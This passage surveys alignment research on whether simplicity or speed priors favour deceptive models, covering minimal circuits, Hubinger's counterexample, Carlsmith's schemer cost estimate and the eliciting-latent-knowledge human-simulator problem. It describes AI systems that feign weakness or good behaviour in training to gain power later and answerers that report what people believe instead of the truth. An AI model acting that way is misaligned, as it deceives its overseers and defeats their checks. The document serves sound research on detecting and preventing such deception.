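Christiano's argument applies only to reasoning that the task doesn't require, and some tasks require an agent. Suppose a circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The smallest circuit that does this may reproduce the opponent's reasoning, including any hostile goals. If the opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games, it can pretend to be a weaker player until then. The circuit reproduces this pretence, predicts the training games correctly, and misleads its users later. Christiano's own example task, predicting his behaviour, also requires a model of an agent.

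The circuit can even pursue an agent's goals more competently than the agent did, if the data consist of a skilled agent's choices with random mistakes mixed in. When the circuit only has to predict those choices fairly well, the smallest circuit won't use gates to store the mistakes.

Human evolution suggests another gap in the argument. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but people don't derive each decision from that aim. They want tasty food and good friends, which helped their ancestors leave descendants. A minimal circuit that had to do equally well in the ancestral environment would probably also pursue food and friends directly, since this takes less computation than working out how each decision affects the number of descendants. It would then keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer help. Christiano's argument relies on deleting the step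 where an agent reasons from a private goal to good performance in training, but this agent has no such step.

### Hubinger's counterexample

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a more general argument against the conjecture. He developed the argument at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. He assumed that, for some set of natural tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well on average works by learning. Such a circuit takes in the data for whichever task comes up, searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that does well on that data, and runs it. He also assumed that, on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, meaning one that appears to work but generalises harmfully.

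Hubinger then combines the N tasks into a single task. The combined task picks one of the originals at random, starts in one of its states, and never crosses into another. If V_i(π) is the expected score of a circuit π on task i, then its expected score on the combined task is

V*(π) = (1/N) Σ V_i(π), over all N tasks.

The smallest circuit that reaches a given score on the combined task is therefore also the smallest that reaches the same average score on the original tasks. By assumption, this is the learning circuit, and on one of the original tasks it finds and runs a deceptive policy. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

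One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", or even the assumption that the circuit performs a search, so the same proof would work for any other property. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the assumptions are true. Hubinger agreed that the proof was general, but replied that the story about search makes the assumptions plausible.

The key step in that story is that the fastest search does not find the fastest policy. A learning circuit needs enough gates to run whatever policy it finds, say for up to a million steps on a built-in interpreter, and the most demanding task determines that limit. The circuit needs the same number of gates for any policy that stays within the limit, so on the easier tasks nothing favours an efficient policy over a wasteful one.

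However, the search uses gates for every candidate it tries. If it tries programs in order of length, finding a program of ℓ bits that needs t steps takes on the order of 2^ℓ × t gates. A program that is ten bits shorter but a hundred times slower therefore takes about a tenth as many gates to find. Levin's search trades length against time at the same rate. So even if the outer prior penalises computation heavily, a search of this kind inside the circuit penalises it only lightly and favours short programs. Hubinger expected trouble from such a search because he thought the simplest programs for sufficiently complex tasks are likely to be misaligned optimisers. But he noted that this argument about the simplest programs doesn't carry over straightforwardly to actual machine-learning systems.

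This also explains why deleting constant gates doesn't help. The deceptive policy is data for the interpreter, not part of the circuit's wiring. The gates that compute whether to behave well when the interpreter runs one policy compute something else when it runs another, so their outputs can vary across the tasks.

The main objection was to the assumption that the smallest circuit learns at all. If a minimal circuit contains no unnecessary computation, it should have the results of the search built in rather than perform the search. Hubinger answered that a lookup table grows with every new problem, while a learning algorithm does not. Suppose each problem is given as 1,000 bits of training data and its solution is a 20-bit program. Running every 20-bit program for a million steps takes on the order of 10^12 gates, but a table with a row for every possible set of data would need 2^1000 rows.

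The critic accepted that a table would lose to a search when there are enough possible inputs, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat the search. This is certainly true for some problems. For example, one can find an XOR of input positions that fits the data by solving linear equations, without trying any candidates. Hubinger, however, gave the example of minimising an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. To settle the matter for a realistic set of tasks, someone would have to prove that no small circuit can do them without search, and such lower bounds are notoriously hard to prove.

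Even if Hubinger's assumptions hold, it may still be true that a search for small circuits never produces deception by itself. In his example the deception comes from a second search inside the circuit, and in the game example it comes from the opponent. If this narrower conjecture is true, the task would be to make the circuit's internal searches favour small circuits too. Hubinger called this problem "forwarding the guarantee" and left it open.

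One idea is to have people judge a model's forecasts partly by how it made them. If the model makes a forecast by training a second model, people who understand why a search for small circuits is safer would trust the forecast more when the model used such a search. Training on their judgements would push the model towards safer searches. This works only if the safer search can find models about as good as those from an ordinary search, which is unclear. Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computation cannot be the whole solution but might be part of one.

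### How much the extra reasoning costs

Even a prior that penalises computation will barely disfavour an agent whose private reasoning requires almost no computation. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) tried to assess how much computation this reasoning requires in a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, which Carlsmith thinks is plausibly quite easy. It also has to keep checking whether to act yet. He expects this to be harder, at least for models that are only somewhat better than humans, because developers may set traps that look like opportunities. A schemer that thinks too much about this does worse at its task, and one that sabotages its work during training also has to hide the sabotage. But a schemer can have a simpler goal, since many different goals give it a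 reason to do well in training.

Carlsmith makes a rough comparison between the extra computation a schemer needs and the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. He considers a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. For the saving, he supposes that a model with a trillion parameters already represents concepts such as honesty, so that making one of them its goal takes at most a millionth of its parameters, or 0.0001%. A simpler goal can save no more than this. He guesses that the extra computation matters more than the saving, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The extra computation might matter less if the model reasons in parallel with its other work, or remembers its decision instead of making it afresh each time. He also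 thinks that both effects could easily be too small to influence training.

Comparing the two percentages assumes that a given share of the computation matters about as much as the same share of the parameters, and whether it does depends on the prior. In a network that uses each parameter once per input, the number of gates grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. The percentages are therefore comparable under a circuit prior, and the schemer's extra computation outweighs its saving in parameters by a factor of about 1,000. Under S_Kt, 0.1% more running time adds only log2(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits. A goal that is one bit shorter more than offsets this, and the saving could be far larger, since a millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters. Under a pure program prior, the extra time carries no penalty. The schemer may still need a longer description because,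 as Carlsmith notes, the model's weights may have to encode the extra reasoning.

So Christiano's intuition holds up fairly well for an agent that behaves well only as a means to something else, as long as the prior penalises each gate and the agent's reasoning is not part of a more general search. Carlsmith adds, without giving the point much weight, that such an agent may also be worse at the task than a model whose tastes and habits all concern it, much as someone who stacks bricks for money may do it less well than someone who loves stacking them.

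None of this is a theorem about trained networks. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warned that many arguments about speed priors lack formal proofs, and that it is unclear how well they apply to neural networks. In August 2026 *What just happened?*, a retrospective of AI alignment that links to Christiano's 2018 post, argued that science progresses by developing new concepts and complained that most alignment research no longer aims to do this. One reader replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. If so, researchers may never define a daemon precisely enough to prove or refute Christiano's conjecture.

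## Counting bits: why a short program may predict the human, 2020 to 2021

A question-answerer can mislead people without containing an agent that plans to. The human simulator from the vault example has no hidden goal, but it gives a false answer whenever a person who saw the same footage would be wrong. A program prior will still select it if it is shorter than the direct translator. In 2020 and 2021 Christiano gave a reason to expect it to be shorter. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which he and two colleagues published in December 2021, started from the opposite guess.

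### The pointer argument

Christiano described the training plan that worried him in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). Developers train one system to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The training questions are ones that people can answer reliably. If the system buys a stock because it predicts a merger, the developers want to hear about the merger and the talks between executives that made it likely. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many optimists expected a plan like this to work once models were smart enough.

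He worried that training would instead produce what he had called in 2020 an instrumental policy, which answers well only because doing so gives a low training loss. The human simulator is an example. Such a policy resembles the learned agent of the 2018 debate, but it need not aim at anything beyond the low loss.

A system might have to predict from several days of video whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Either kind of question-answerer, the human simulator or the direct translator, needs a model of the world that covers Alice, the trains and much else. If that model is good enough, it also covers the people who write the training labels. The human simulator therefore only has to add a pointer to the part of the model that predicts what someone will enter in the training set. The direct translator has to add rules that connect words to the model's concepts, and the meanings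 of words include a great many arbitrary facts that no short program can generate.

Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, made the comparison more precise in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). In his version, both solutions start from the same facts about the scene and deduce further statements from them. The human simulator treats the question as a string of characters, without interpreting it, and searches the deduced statements for one about how the human answers that string. The direct translator has to turn the question into a statement in the model's internal language, find the answer, and turn that back into words.

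Christiano made up some figures to illustrate the gap. The world model takes N bits, say a trillion, the simulator's pointer takes 1,000 and the translator's rules take 10,000. The complete descriptions are then N + 1,000 and N + 10,000 bits long. Each extra bit halves a solution's weight under a program prior, so the prior odds in favour of the human simulator are

2^(−(N + 1,000)) / 2^(−(N + 10,000)) = 2^9,000,

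a number with 2,710 digits. The size of the world model cancels out.

Switching to a different universal machine would not make the translator the shorter program here. If each of two machines can run the other's programs using a 1,000-bit interpreter, switching between them changes the gap by at most 2,000 bits. But a gap of 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of the whole description, so the argument holds only if the learner takes every bit into account.

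The translator might also be much shorter than 10,000 bits, because it too can use the world model's representation of people. A model that predicts what people say must contain a lot of information about what their words mean. Hubinger thought it very plausible that the translator could reuse this information and close the gap in length, but he gave two cases in which it could not. If the world model represents people as networks of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings. If it represents them at a higher level, with an explicit procedure for answering questions, that procedure includes their mistakes and biases. The simplest way to reuse it would copy those too, and the result would be another human simulator.

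Open-ended questions could widen the gap again. A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out that a question like "How should I go about designing a chair?" has many honest answers, and that choosing among them requires understanding what the asker cares about. A translator that did this well might need something close to a model of the person. Christiano replied that getting honest answers to narrow factual questions first would be enough. People could then settle the open-ended ones by debate, using the factual answers as evidence.

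### Learning both answerers together

The translator's full description contains some information twice, because the world model includes people who use language and the translator's rules specify that language again. The human simulator avoids this repetition by inferring the language from the people. To remove it from the translator, Christiano proposed inferring much of the description of the people from the language.

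In his scheme, one world model feeds two answerers, a direct translator and a human simulator. People answer the training questions correctly, so the two answerers should agree on them. The prior fills in the model in two stages. The first stage picks both answerers and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. The second repeatedly picks the other half at random until the answerers agree on all the training questions.

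The agreement test reduces the number of bits needed to specify a completion of the model. If only one in 1,024 completions passes, we can specify a passing completion by its position in a list of those that pass, which takes ten fewer bits than its position in the full list. In general, if a random completion passes with probability p, the test saves log2(1/p) bits.

People in a randomly completed world model could use words in any way at all, so agreement is very rare. Christiano assumed that picking people at random is about as likely to produce correct usage as picking a translator at random. A correct translator takes 10,000 bits, so p is 2^(−10,000) and the total comes to

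(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

One reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two answerers. Christiano answered that the simulator's 1,000 bits are irrelevant to this step. They measure how hard it is to look up what the person would say, whereas p measures how likely the person is to be right.

The total equals the length of the human simulator alone, so odds of 2^9,000 to one become even. The scheme can't do better than that, because agreement never requires more than about 10,000 bits. Building a copy of the translator into the part of the world model that produces human answers is always enough to force agreement. This sets a minimum for p and so limits the saving.

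The test could easily do worse, because a random world model might be more likely to produce correct language than a random set of rules. Christiano's deliberately silly example is a simulation of physics from the big bang that runs until language users take over the world. If the language users in one of every 2^4,000 such worlds used our words correctly, the test would save only 4,000 bits, and the human simulator would keep a lead of 6,000.

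A program prior could in principle find the saving by itself, because a program can contain stage one and an instruction to search for a second half that passes the test. But the program would have to carry out an enormous search every time it ran. Solomonoff's prior ignores running time, which matters for any practical learner, so Christiano moved the search into training. For neural networks, he hoped to avoid repeating the whole search at every training step by making small alternating updates to the two halves, much as engineers already train pairs of competing networks.

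### A second way of labelling

Even odds still leave the outcome to luck, so Christiano proposed two ways of labelling to improve them. In the quick way, a person on the scene answers the question. In the careful way, people collect camera footage, many witnesses' answers and traces from computer programs, and consult other AI systems before they decide. They can also label hypothetical scenarios this way, including ones in which somebody blackmails or deceives the person on the scene.

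A small dataset contains only questions that the quick method gets right. A large dataset adds some cases, perhaps a tenth as many, in which the careful method exposed a mistake by the quick one. The two outputs have to agree on the small dataset, but only the main output has to fit the large one.

A main output that predicts the quick labels now fails on the added cases, but one that predicts the careful labels still fits. Christiano supposed the careful predictor would take 2,000 bits. The main combinations then compare as follows.

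| Main output | Second output | Bits for the two outputs | Saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Predicts quick labels | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Direct translator | Predicts careful labels | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts careful labels | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts careful labels | Predicts quick labels | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000, by assumption | More than N + 1,000 |
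| Predicts quick labels | Any | – | – | Does not fit the large dataset |

The shortest combination has the direct translator as its main output, but this depends on what Christiano called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". The small dataset must be rich enough to determine correct language. Agreement between the two kinds of label must be unsurprising, or the fourth row gets shorter. And the careful labels must take more bits to predict than the quick ones. His main reason to expect this was that the careful labellers consult AI systems as large as the model. A model can't easily simulate systems its own size, so it would need a trickier way to predict their contributions. He worried that an efficient predictor of the quick labels might need equally complicated tricks, which would remove the advantage.

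### How the remedy breaks

In the rest of *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger looked for shorter descriptions that the scheme would select over the intended one. He found several, most of which rely on the same weakness. Stage one can impose conditions on stage two other than the agreement test, and any such condition saves bits in the same way and adds only the bits needed to state it.

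A human simulator, for instance, can leave the whole world model to stage two and require only that it be logically consistent, which could save many bits. The intended model can add the same requirement, but the two savings may overlap. If consistency already determines 3,000 bits of how people use language, agreement saves only 7,000 more, and the translator is again 3,000 bits behind.

Another condition requires the world model to predict one part of each training input from the rest. Hubinger thought this condition was probably the most damaging to Christiano's version. It is very short to state, but it could determine most of the world model, including language. Requiring agreement would then save no further bits.

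The condition works only because the test runs on the training data, which leaks information about the data into the prior. Hubinger's fix was to run the test on all possible inputs. But people are wrong about many of those, so the test can require agreement only where the person ought to understand the question. This creates a new loophole he called "rocks for brains". If stage two supplies a person who understands nothing, the test never applies and the model passes automatically. If specifying such a person takes 50 bits, at least one completion in 2^50 passes, so the test saves at most 50 bits instead of 10,000.

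Some shortcuts distort the world model itself. Describing what people would do after living for a million years takes many bits, and no training example covers this, so a model in which people always choose to die sooner is shorter and still fits the training data. Hubinger constructed a version of the prior that reduces the advantage of this kind of shortcut, but only by a factor of two. He also pointed out that the original calculation did not count the bits needed to choose which parts of the model belong in stage one.

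He had partial fixes for most of these problems. For the "rocks for brains" problem, he suggested limiting the test to basic facts about the world, if someone could define "basic" briefly without using a model of a person. Christiano did not think his own algorithm had succeeded either, though he remained fairly optimistic that some approach would. The failures seem to follow from the design, because the scheme rewards any description that exploits a condition, and honest translation is only one of many candidates.

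### Does the model of the human come free?

Christiano and colleagues began with a human simulator that takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It needs its own model of how a person thinks, including every concept, the relations between concepts, and a method of inference. The direct translator only needs to specify where each concept appears in the predictor. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator. The penalty could be weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero, or stopping training early.

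The translator's advantage should be even larger for an answerer that handles a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator then needs only a few concepts, but the simulator has to model nearly the whole person, because people draw on everything they know when they interpret a video. One reliable narrow answerer would already be useful, since developers could require a more general one to match its answers.

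This guess and the pointer argument are compatible because they differ in whether the human simulator's length includes the model of the person. Suppose the pointer takes 1,000 bits, the translation 10,000, and a complete model of a person a million. If the predictor already contains the model, the simulator needs only the pointer and is 9,000 bits shorter than the translator. If the simulator has to include its own model instead, it is 990,000 bits longer.

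Christiano and colleagues thought that an answerer trained together with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's knowledge of people. The pointer argument is therefore the more relevant one for systems that learn about the world and answer questions in the same training run. They still set that argument aside, for two reasons. First, a simulator that includes its own model of a person is a problem for predictors in any domain, even domains that contain no people. Second, preventing reuse would not be enough, because even a complete model of a person can be shorter than the translation.

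### A predictor too large to translate

A model of a person stays the same length whichever predictor is used, but the translation can be longer for some predictors than for others. Suppose a predictor represents the world as physical fields, and an answerer has to report how many people are in the room. The translation has to pass through atoms, molecules and solid objects, and each layer can make it longer. Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious limit to this growth. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator is the shorter program even if it reuses nothing from the predictor.

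They worked out a version of the argument in the Game of Life. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. From these counts, people infer objects with simple behaviours: one kind stays still, another flickers, another moves diagonally. The human simulator has to contain descriptions of these behaviours, while the translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If there are ten kinds of object, each 100 by 100 cells, the patterns can take up to 100,000 bits. The descriptions of behaviour grow much more slowly with the size of the objects, since "moves diagonally" is equally short for a large object and a small one.

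Christiano and colleagues conceded that the physics example isn't particularly realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. Their point was that a complexity penalty gives no guarantee. They added that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough that translating them would take a long program.

Still, a translator need not spell out every pattern. In the Game of Life, "the smallest pattern that moves diagonally" identifies the glider without drawing it. Christiano and colleagues suggested specifying a diamond in a similar way, as some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, and then searching the predictor for whatever fits. This generalises the two-stage remedy, because requiring consistency determines most of the translation. It is hard, however, to describe the set of candidates briefly without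 including the human simulator, which also gives consistent answers about diamonds.

They also considered having the learner use the translator to shorten the description of the predictor. A translator gives sensible answers only with predictors whose concepts are in the right places, so anyone who has the translator and knows how people think also knows a good deal about the predictor. The human simulator reveals little about the predictor except how it represents the footage, because it works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. The predictor and translator together might therefore be shorter than the predictor and simulator.

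But shortening a predictor that is already short saves few bits. The rule of the Game of Life fits in 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours, however many cells there are. A realistic predictor would also have to describe the world's initial state, including its people, which takes many more bits. Christiano and colleagues doubted that these extra bits would help the translator, because the human simulator shortens the description of the people just as well.

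Another way to change the comparison is to lengthen the simulator. Earlier in 2021, Christiano had suggested that AI assistants could design increasingly elaborate sensors for the human judges, so that a simulator of those judges would have to model the sensors too. But he suspected that the simulator could use simple shortcuts that omitted most of the sensors' details, which would give the translator only a modest, fixed advantage. He and his colleagues found penalties on computation more promising, because a person's inferences take computation to carry out even when they can be described briefly.

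### When the labels are wrong

So far the labels have been perfect and only the prior has separated the two answerers, but mistakes in the labels also separate them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a developer who shows a model a long list of true answers to copy and a list of false ones to avoid, but puts one answer in the wrong list. "Tell the truth" no longer fits the data exactly, while "say what the questioner believes" does. A model that has learned the second rule can correctly tell a questioner who dislikes superstition that nothing happens when you break a mirror. Asked for a profound insight, it tells the same person that their political opponents cause all the world's problems.

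A strong prior can outweigh only a limited number of such mistakes. Suppose the direct translator is 9,000 bits shorter than the human simulator, and that on each mislabelled example the translator gives the recorded answer a probability of 1% while the simulator gives it 99%. Each mistake then shifts the odds towards the simulator by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits, so about 1,360 mistakes cancel the translator's advantage. In a million labels, that is an error rate of about 0.14%. If developers keep collecting data with the same error rate, the simulator's better fit will eventually outweigh any fixed prior.

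Only mistakes that the model can predict have this effect. In one of Christiano's examples, a person counts the chairs in a room and misses one hidden from view. The resulting wrong label favours the human simulator only if the model represents both the chair and the fact that the person will overlook it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought errors in the data were the central obstacle for sufficiently powerful systems. Christiano and colleagues were more worried about the prior, because they saw several ways to reduce the errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, so that ordinary differences in wording would not count against the translator. They could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, and discard the example if this leaves the person unsure. They could also look for the few examples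 that most strongly push the model towards simulating a human, and recheck or remove them.

It would also help if the translator could learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably leave no mistakes in the training data, whereas a billion examples require a rate below one in a billion. One obvious way to learn from fewer examples is to let the answerer share parameters with the predictor, but this also lets the human simulator reuse the predictor's model of a person instead of encoding its own.

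## Counting gates: whether small circuits avoid simulating the human, since 2021

A human simulator that reuses the predictor's model of a person may be the shorter program. But it still has to carry out the person's reasoning every time someone asks a question, and a circuit prior penalises that computation.

### What each answerer has to compute

The predictor has inferred what is happening before anyone asks whether the diamond is in the vault, so the direct translator only has to look up the answer. The human simulator, by contrast, may have to run inference through its whole model of the person to answer even one simple question.

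Christiano and colleagues proposed turning this difference into a penalty. Training would minimise the error on the labelled questions plus a term that grows with how much computation the answerer performs. If the labels contain no mistakes, both answerers have the same error, so training would favour the one that performs less computation. A circuit prior is a version of this penalty that counts gates.

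As with length, though, the number of gates the translator needs may grow with the predictor, while the number the simulator needs depends only on the person. In a predictor with 10^13 variables, answering almost any question may require reading many of them. Suppose the translator reads one variable in a thousand and uses one gate for each, so it needs 10^10 gates. If the model of the person has 10^8 variables and the simulator uses ten gates for each, it needs only 10^9. These figures are made up, but if the simulator's size is fixed and the translator's keeps growing with the predictor, a large enough predictor makes the translator the larger circuit.

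Christiano later suggested that the translator can't be much larger than the predictor, apart from what the person's concepts add to its size, because it only has to report what the predictor itself uses. But even a translator a thousandth the size of the predictor gets arbitrarily large as the predictor does. People may also ask about things the predictor never explicitly computes. For example, the predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the walls without computing whether the diamond is inside them, and some questions of this kind take far more computation to answer.

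However, the simulator's size is fixed only if the person's inferences are easy to compute. If 40 yes-or-no unknowns all affect one another, there are 2^40 possible combinations, or about 10^12. A simulator that goes through all of them needs at least that many gates, a hundred times more than the translator above. No answerer can do exact inference about the real world, so a simulator would do the best it could with a limited number of gates, and would give better answers with more. The translator uses inferences the predictor has already made, so it needs no gates to repeat them. A larger predictor makes more of these inferences, so the translator's advantage might grow with the predictor instead of shrinking.

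This argument depends on training questions that take a lot of computation to answer from the video, that the predictor has answered anyway, and that people can still label with confidence. Asking what an encrypted message in the video says wouldn't help. The simulator can't work it out, but neither can the predictor, so the translator gains nothing. The translator must also save more computation on the training questions than any other shortcut. If the simulator can save more by using a few rules of thumb about how people read videos, training will favour the rules of thumb. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some clever dataset would meet these conditions, and they were much more hopeful about this problem than about the earlier ones.

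### Reading the answer off the predictor

The simulator could skip inference altogether if the predictor has already done it. A predictor of a world with people in it may well compute what those people believe. If the penalty counts only the answerer's own gates, copying one of those beliefs would barely increase it.

Christiano worried about several versions of this in 2021. Somebody in the predicted world might be thinking about the same question. Somebody who wanted to sabotage the training might write down answers that do well in it, so that a fast answerer would copy them. Or the predictor might compute only some useful fragments of the person's reasoning. Because the predictor runs before anyone has asked a question, it would have to cover many possible questions, but it could describe much of its internal state in ordinary language, so that simple lookups would be enough to answer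 them.

A natural remedy is to count all the computation behind whatever the answerer reads, including the predictor's, toward the answerer's total. If a person believes there is a cat in the room because there is one, the predictor has to compute that the cat is there before it can compute the belief, so the honest answer takes less total computation than reporting what the person believes.

Christiano and colleagues described penalizing answerers that depend on variables late in the predictor's computation. This resembles attaching an answerer to every layer of a neural network and preferring those attached to earlier layers. The answerer's own computation needs a penalty too, because otherwise the answerer could avoid the first penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

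In their example, a robber takes the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether a person will see the rip.

But the robber could instead tamper with the camera first, so that it will always show the diamond, and go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the robber may or may not take it. An answerer could therefore save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut saves computation anywhere in the training data, the penalty favours it, and the resulting answerer will call the diamond safe even when a perfect deception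 has hidden its theft.

### Other ways to tell the two apart

The translator relies on far more details of its predictor than the simulator does. For example, the translator might look for a diamond by checking whether variable 38 equals variable 187. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising an answerer by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

A simulator can get round this by storing a description of its predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. It then works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible score, and the check adds little computation. The check also makes the simulator longer, but only slightly if the predictor has a short description, as one built on the rule of the Game of Life would.

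Another idea is to compare answers across different inputs. Two worlds might have nearly identical actions and footage, with tampering that is obvious in one and too subtle to see in the other. The simulator reports tampering only in the first, which should look suspicious to anyone who sees both answers. If the checkers choose the inputs at random, the simulator has to produce each answer without information about which others it must match, and there are exponentially many possibilities. Telling the truth might then be the way to stay consistent that takes the least computation.

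Christiano and colleagues thought this made penalties on computation more promising, but they suspected that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, which they doubted because several different stories can usually fit the same observations. The computation needed to cheat also depends mostly on what people can check, so for a large enough predictor, cheating may take less computation than translating. They described this argument as "very far from watertight". A simulator might cheat, for instance, by imitating people on the questions they can answer and inventing a consistent world for everything else. That takes more computation than plain imitation, so the consistency check favours the translator at least a little.

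In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran its contest for solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Many of the proposals were attempts to find a further structural difference between the two answerers.

One group tried to detect the model of a person inside the simulator. Such a model should make the simulator easy to convert into a good predictor of human behaviour, so training could penalise any answerer that converts easily. An obfuscated simulator, which gives the same answers but has scrambled workings, could escape this penalty, because extracting the model of the person from it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. Obfuscation also defeats a penalty on answerers that are easy to modify to work with many predictors. However, obfuscation adds gates, so it works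 only if the plain simulator is small enough that its obfuscated version still has fewer gates than the translator.

Other proposals limited how much of the predictor the answerer could read:

- If the answerer chooses what to read, it will sometimes need fewer variables to settle what a person will believe than to settle what is true.
- If developers fix the variables in advance, they may leave the translator with nothing useful. A predictor might keep its knowledge as a list of sentences in whatever order it noticed the facts, so there is no fixed place to look for the diamond.
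- If developers pick variables at random, any selection large enough for the translator will probably also be large enough for a simulator that needs far fewer.

A more gradual approach trains a series of increasingly powerful predictors and penalises only the changes to the answerer between one and the next. For the first, very simple predictor, translation may well be the simplest way to answer, and from then on updating an honest answerer should be easier than replacing it. The Center noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that systems trained to be honest early will stay honest. But a predictor may acquire a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might first track cells and later track whole gliders as well. The translator would then need a new section, and a human simulator for that part could be a smaller addition. The resulting answerer might be honest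 about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer people's questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. In principle, the most efficient compression uses the human simulator to list the worlds a person would consider possible and then encodes one of them. A naive version would have to enumerate every possible world. The Center wasn't sure that any simulator could do this with a feasible amount of computation, and thought the proposal did make a bad answerer's task harder.

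Most of these counterexamples assume that the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. If the gap is large enough, the simulator can obfuscate itself, check its predictor and keep its answers consistent while remaining simpler and faster. Without that gap, several of the penalties might work. So it still matters how many gates each answerer takes.

### What a penalty on time rewards

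Hubinger was more sceptical of the whole approach. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), he argued that a useful prior must favour the translator over the simulator, be practical to implement, and find models that generalise well. He doubted that speed priors meet the last requirement.

He did see one clear advantage in counting gates, which is that a prior can be based on gate count alone. A prior has to divide a total weight of one among all the candidates. Only finitely many circuits have any given number of gates, so the total is finite if the weight falls fast enough with size. But infinitely many programs finish within a thousand steps, because one can always add instructions that the machine never reaches, so a prior based on running time alone can't give them all the same positive weight. A prior that uses running time must also take length into account, and someone has to decide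 how many bits a doubling of the running time is worth.

This decision can change the ranking. Compare a 1,000-bit program that takes a billion steps with a 1,100-bit program that takes a million. At one bit per doubling, as in S_Kt, their scores are about 1,030 and 1,120, so the shorter program ranks first. At 20 bits per doubling, the scores are about 1,598 and 1,499, so the faster program ranks first. Circuits need no such choice, because any rule that gives less weight to circuits with more gates produces the same ranking. Hubinger explained this by saying that the number of gates is a kind of description length. He knew of no particular reason why its balance between length and speed should be the right one for selecting the translator, but also no strong reason why it shouldn't be.

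A strong enough penalty on time leads to memorisation, since looking up a stored answer takes little longer than reading the question. A reader objected that this isn't always true for circuit depth, because even a lookup table needs some depth. If the task is just to return the last bit of the input, a circuit that computes the answer is shallower than the table. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks are unlikely to have such shallow solutions.

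Memorising examples takes many gates, but a lookup table can still be smaller than the true rule if the rule takes many gates too. Recognising one 100-bit example takes 99 gates, plus one to combine it with the others. A table of 1,000 such examples therefore needs fewer than 100,000 gates, so it is smaller than a rule that needs a million. That rule can be the smaller circuit only if there are more than 10,000 examples. If a translator takes many millions of gates, choosing the smallest circuit that fits a small set of carefully labelled questions is unlikely to select it.

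Loops cause a related problem, because a circuit has to contain every round of the loop, and rounds that never matter in training add to its size without helping. Hubinger's example is a set of perfect spheres bouncing in a closed cube, where nearly all the collisions in training are between close neighbours. A short program would check every pair of spheres for collisions with the same few lines of code, since leaving some pairs out would make it longer, while a fast solution would check only close neighbours.

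Suppose there are 1,000 spheres, each sphere can hit only 12 others during training, and checking a pair takes 100 gates.

| Solution | Pairs checked | Gates for the checks | After the spheres mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 499,500 | About 50 million | Correct |
| Check only neighbours | 6,000 | 600,000 | Misses most collisions |

The circuit prior favours the neighbours-only solution by a factor of more than 80. A program prior may favour the other solution, because the neighbours-only solution needs a list of 6,000 pairs, which takes about 120,000 bits at 20 bits per pair unless a simple rule generates it. A circuit could also sort the spheres by their current positions and check those that are close together. That would still work after mixing, but the sorting takes gates that a fixed list of neighbours doesn't need.

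Christiano's argument about minimal circuits applies here. If two spheres never collide in training, the check for a collision between them always gives the same result, and a smallest circuit contains no gate with a constant output. Leaving out such gates was desirable in the debate about learned agents, because it removed the step where an agent decides whether to behave, but here it removes part of the correct physics.

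Hubinger didn't consider the example decisive. The neighbours-only circuit does generalise to new positions within each neighbourhood, and training data with enough mixing would force the circuit to learn the rest. Comparing circuits with the ideal program prior is also unfair, because nobody can compute that prior.

The direct translator has the same problem, though. It needs gates for every location where the diamond might be. If the diamond is never at a particular location in the training data, the smallest circuit that fits the data will leave out the gates for checking there. So a circuit prior that ruled out the human simulator might still produce a translator that works only for the kinds of theft in its training data.

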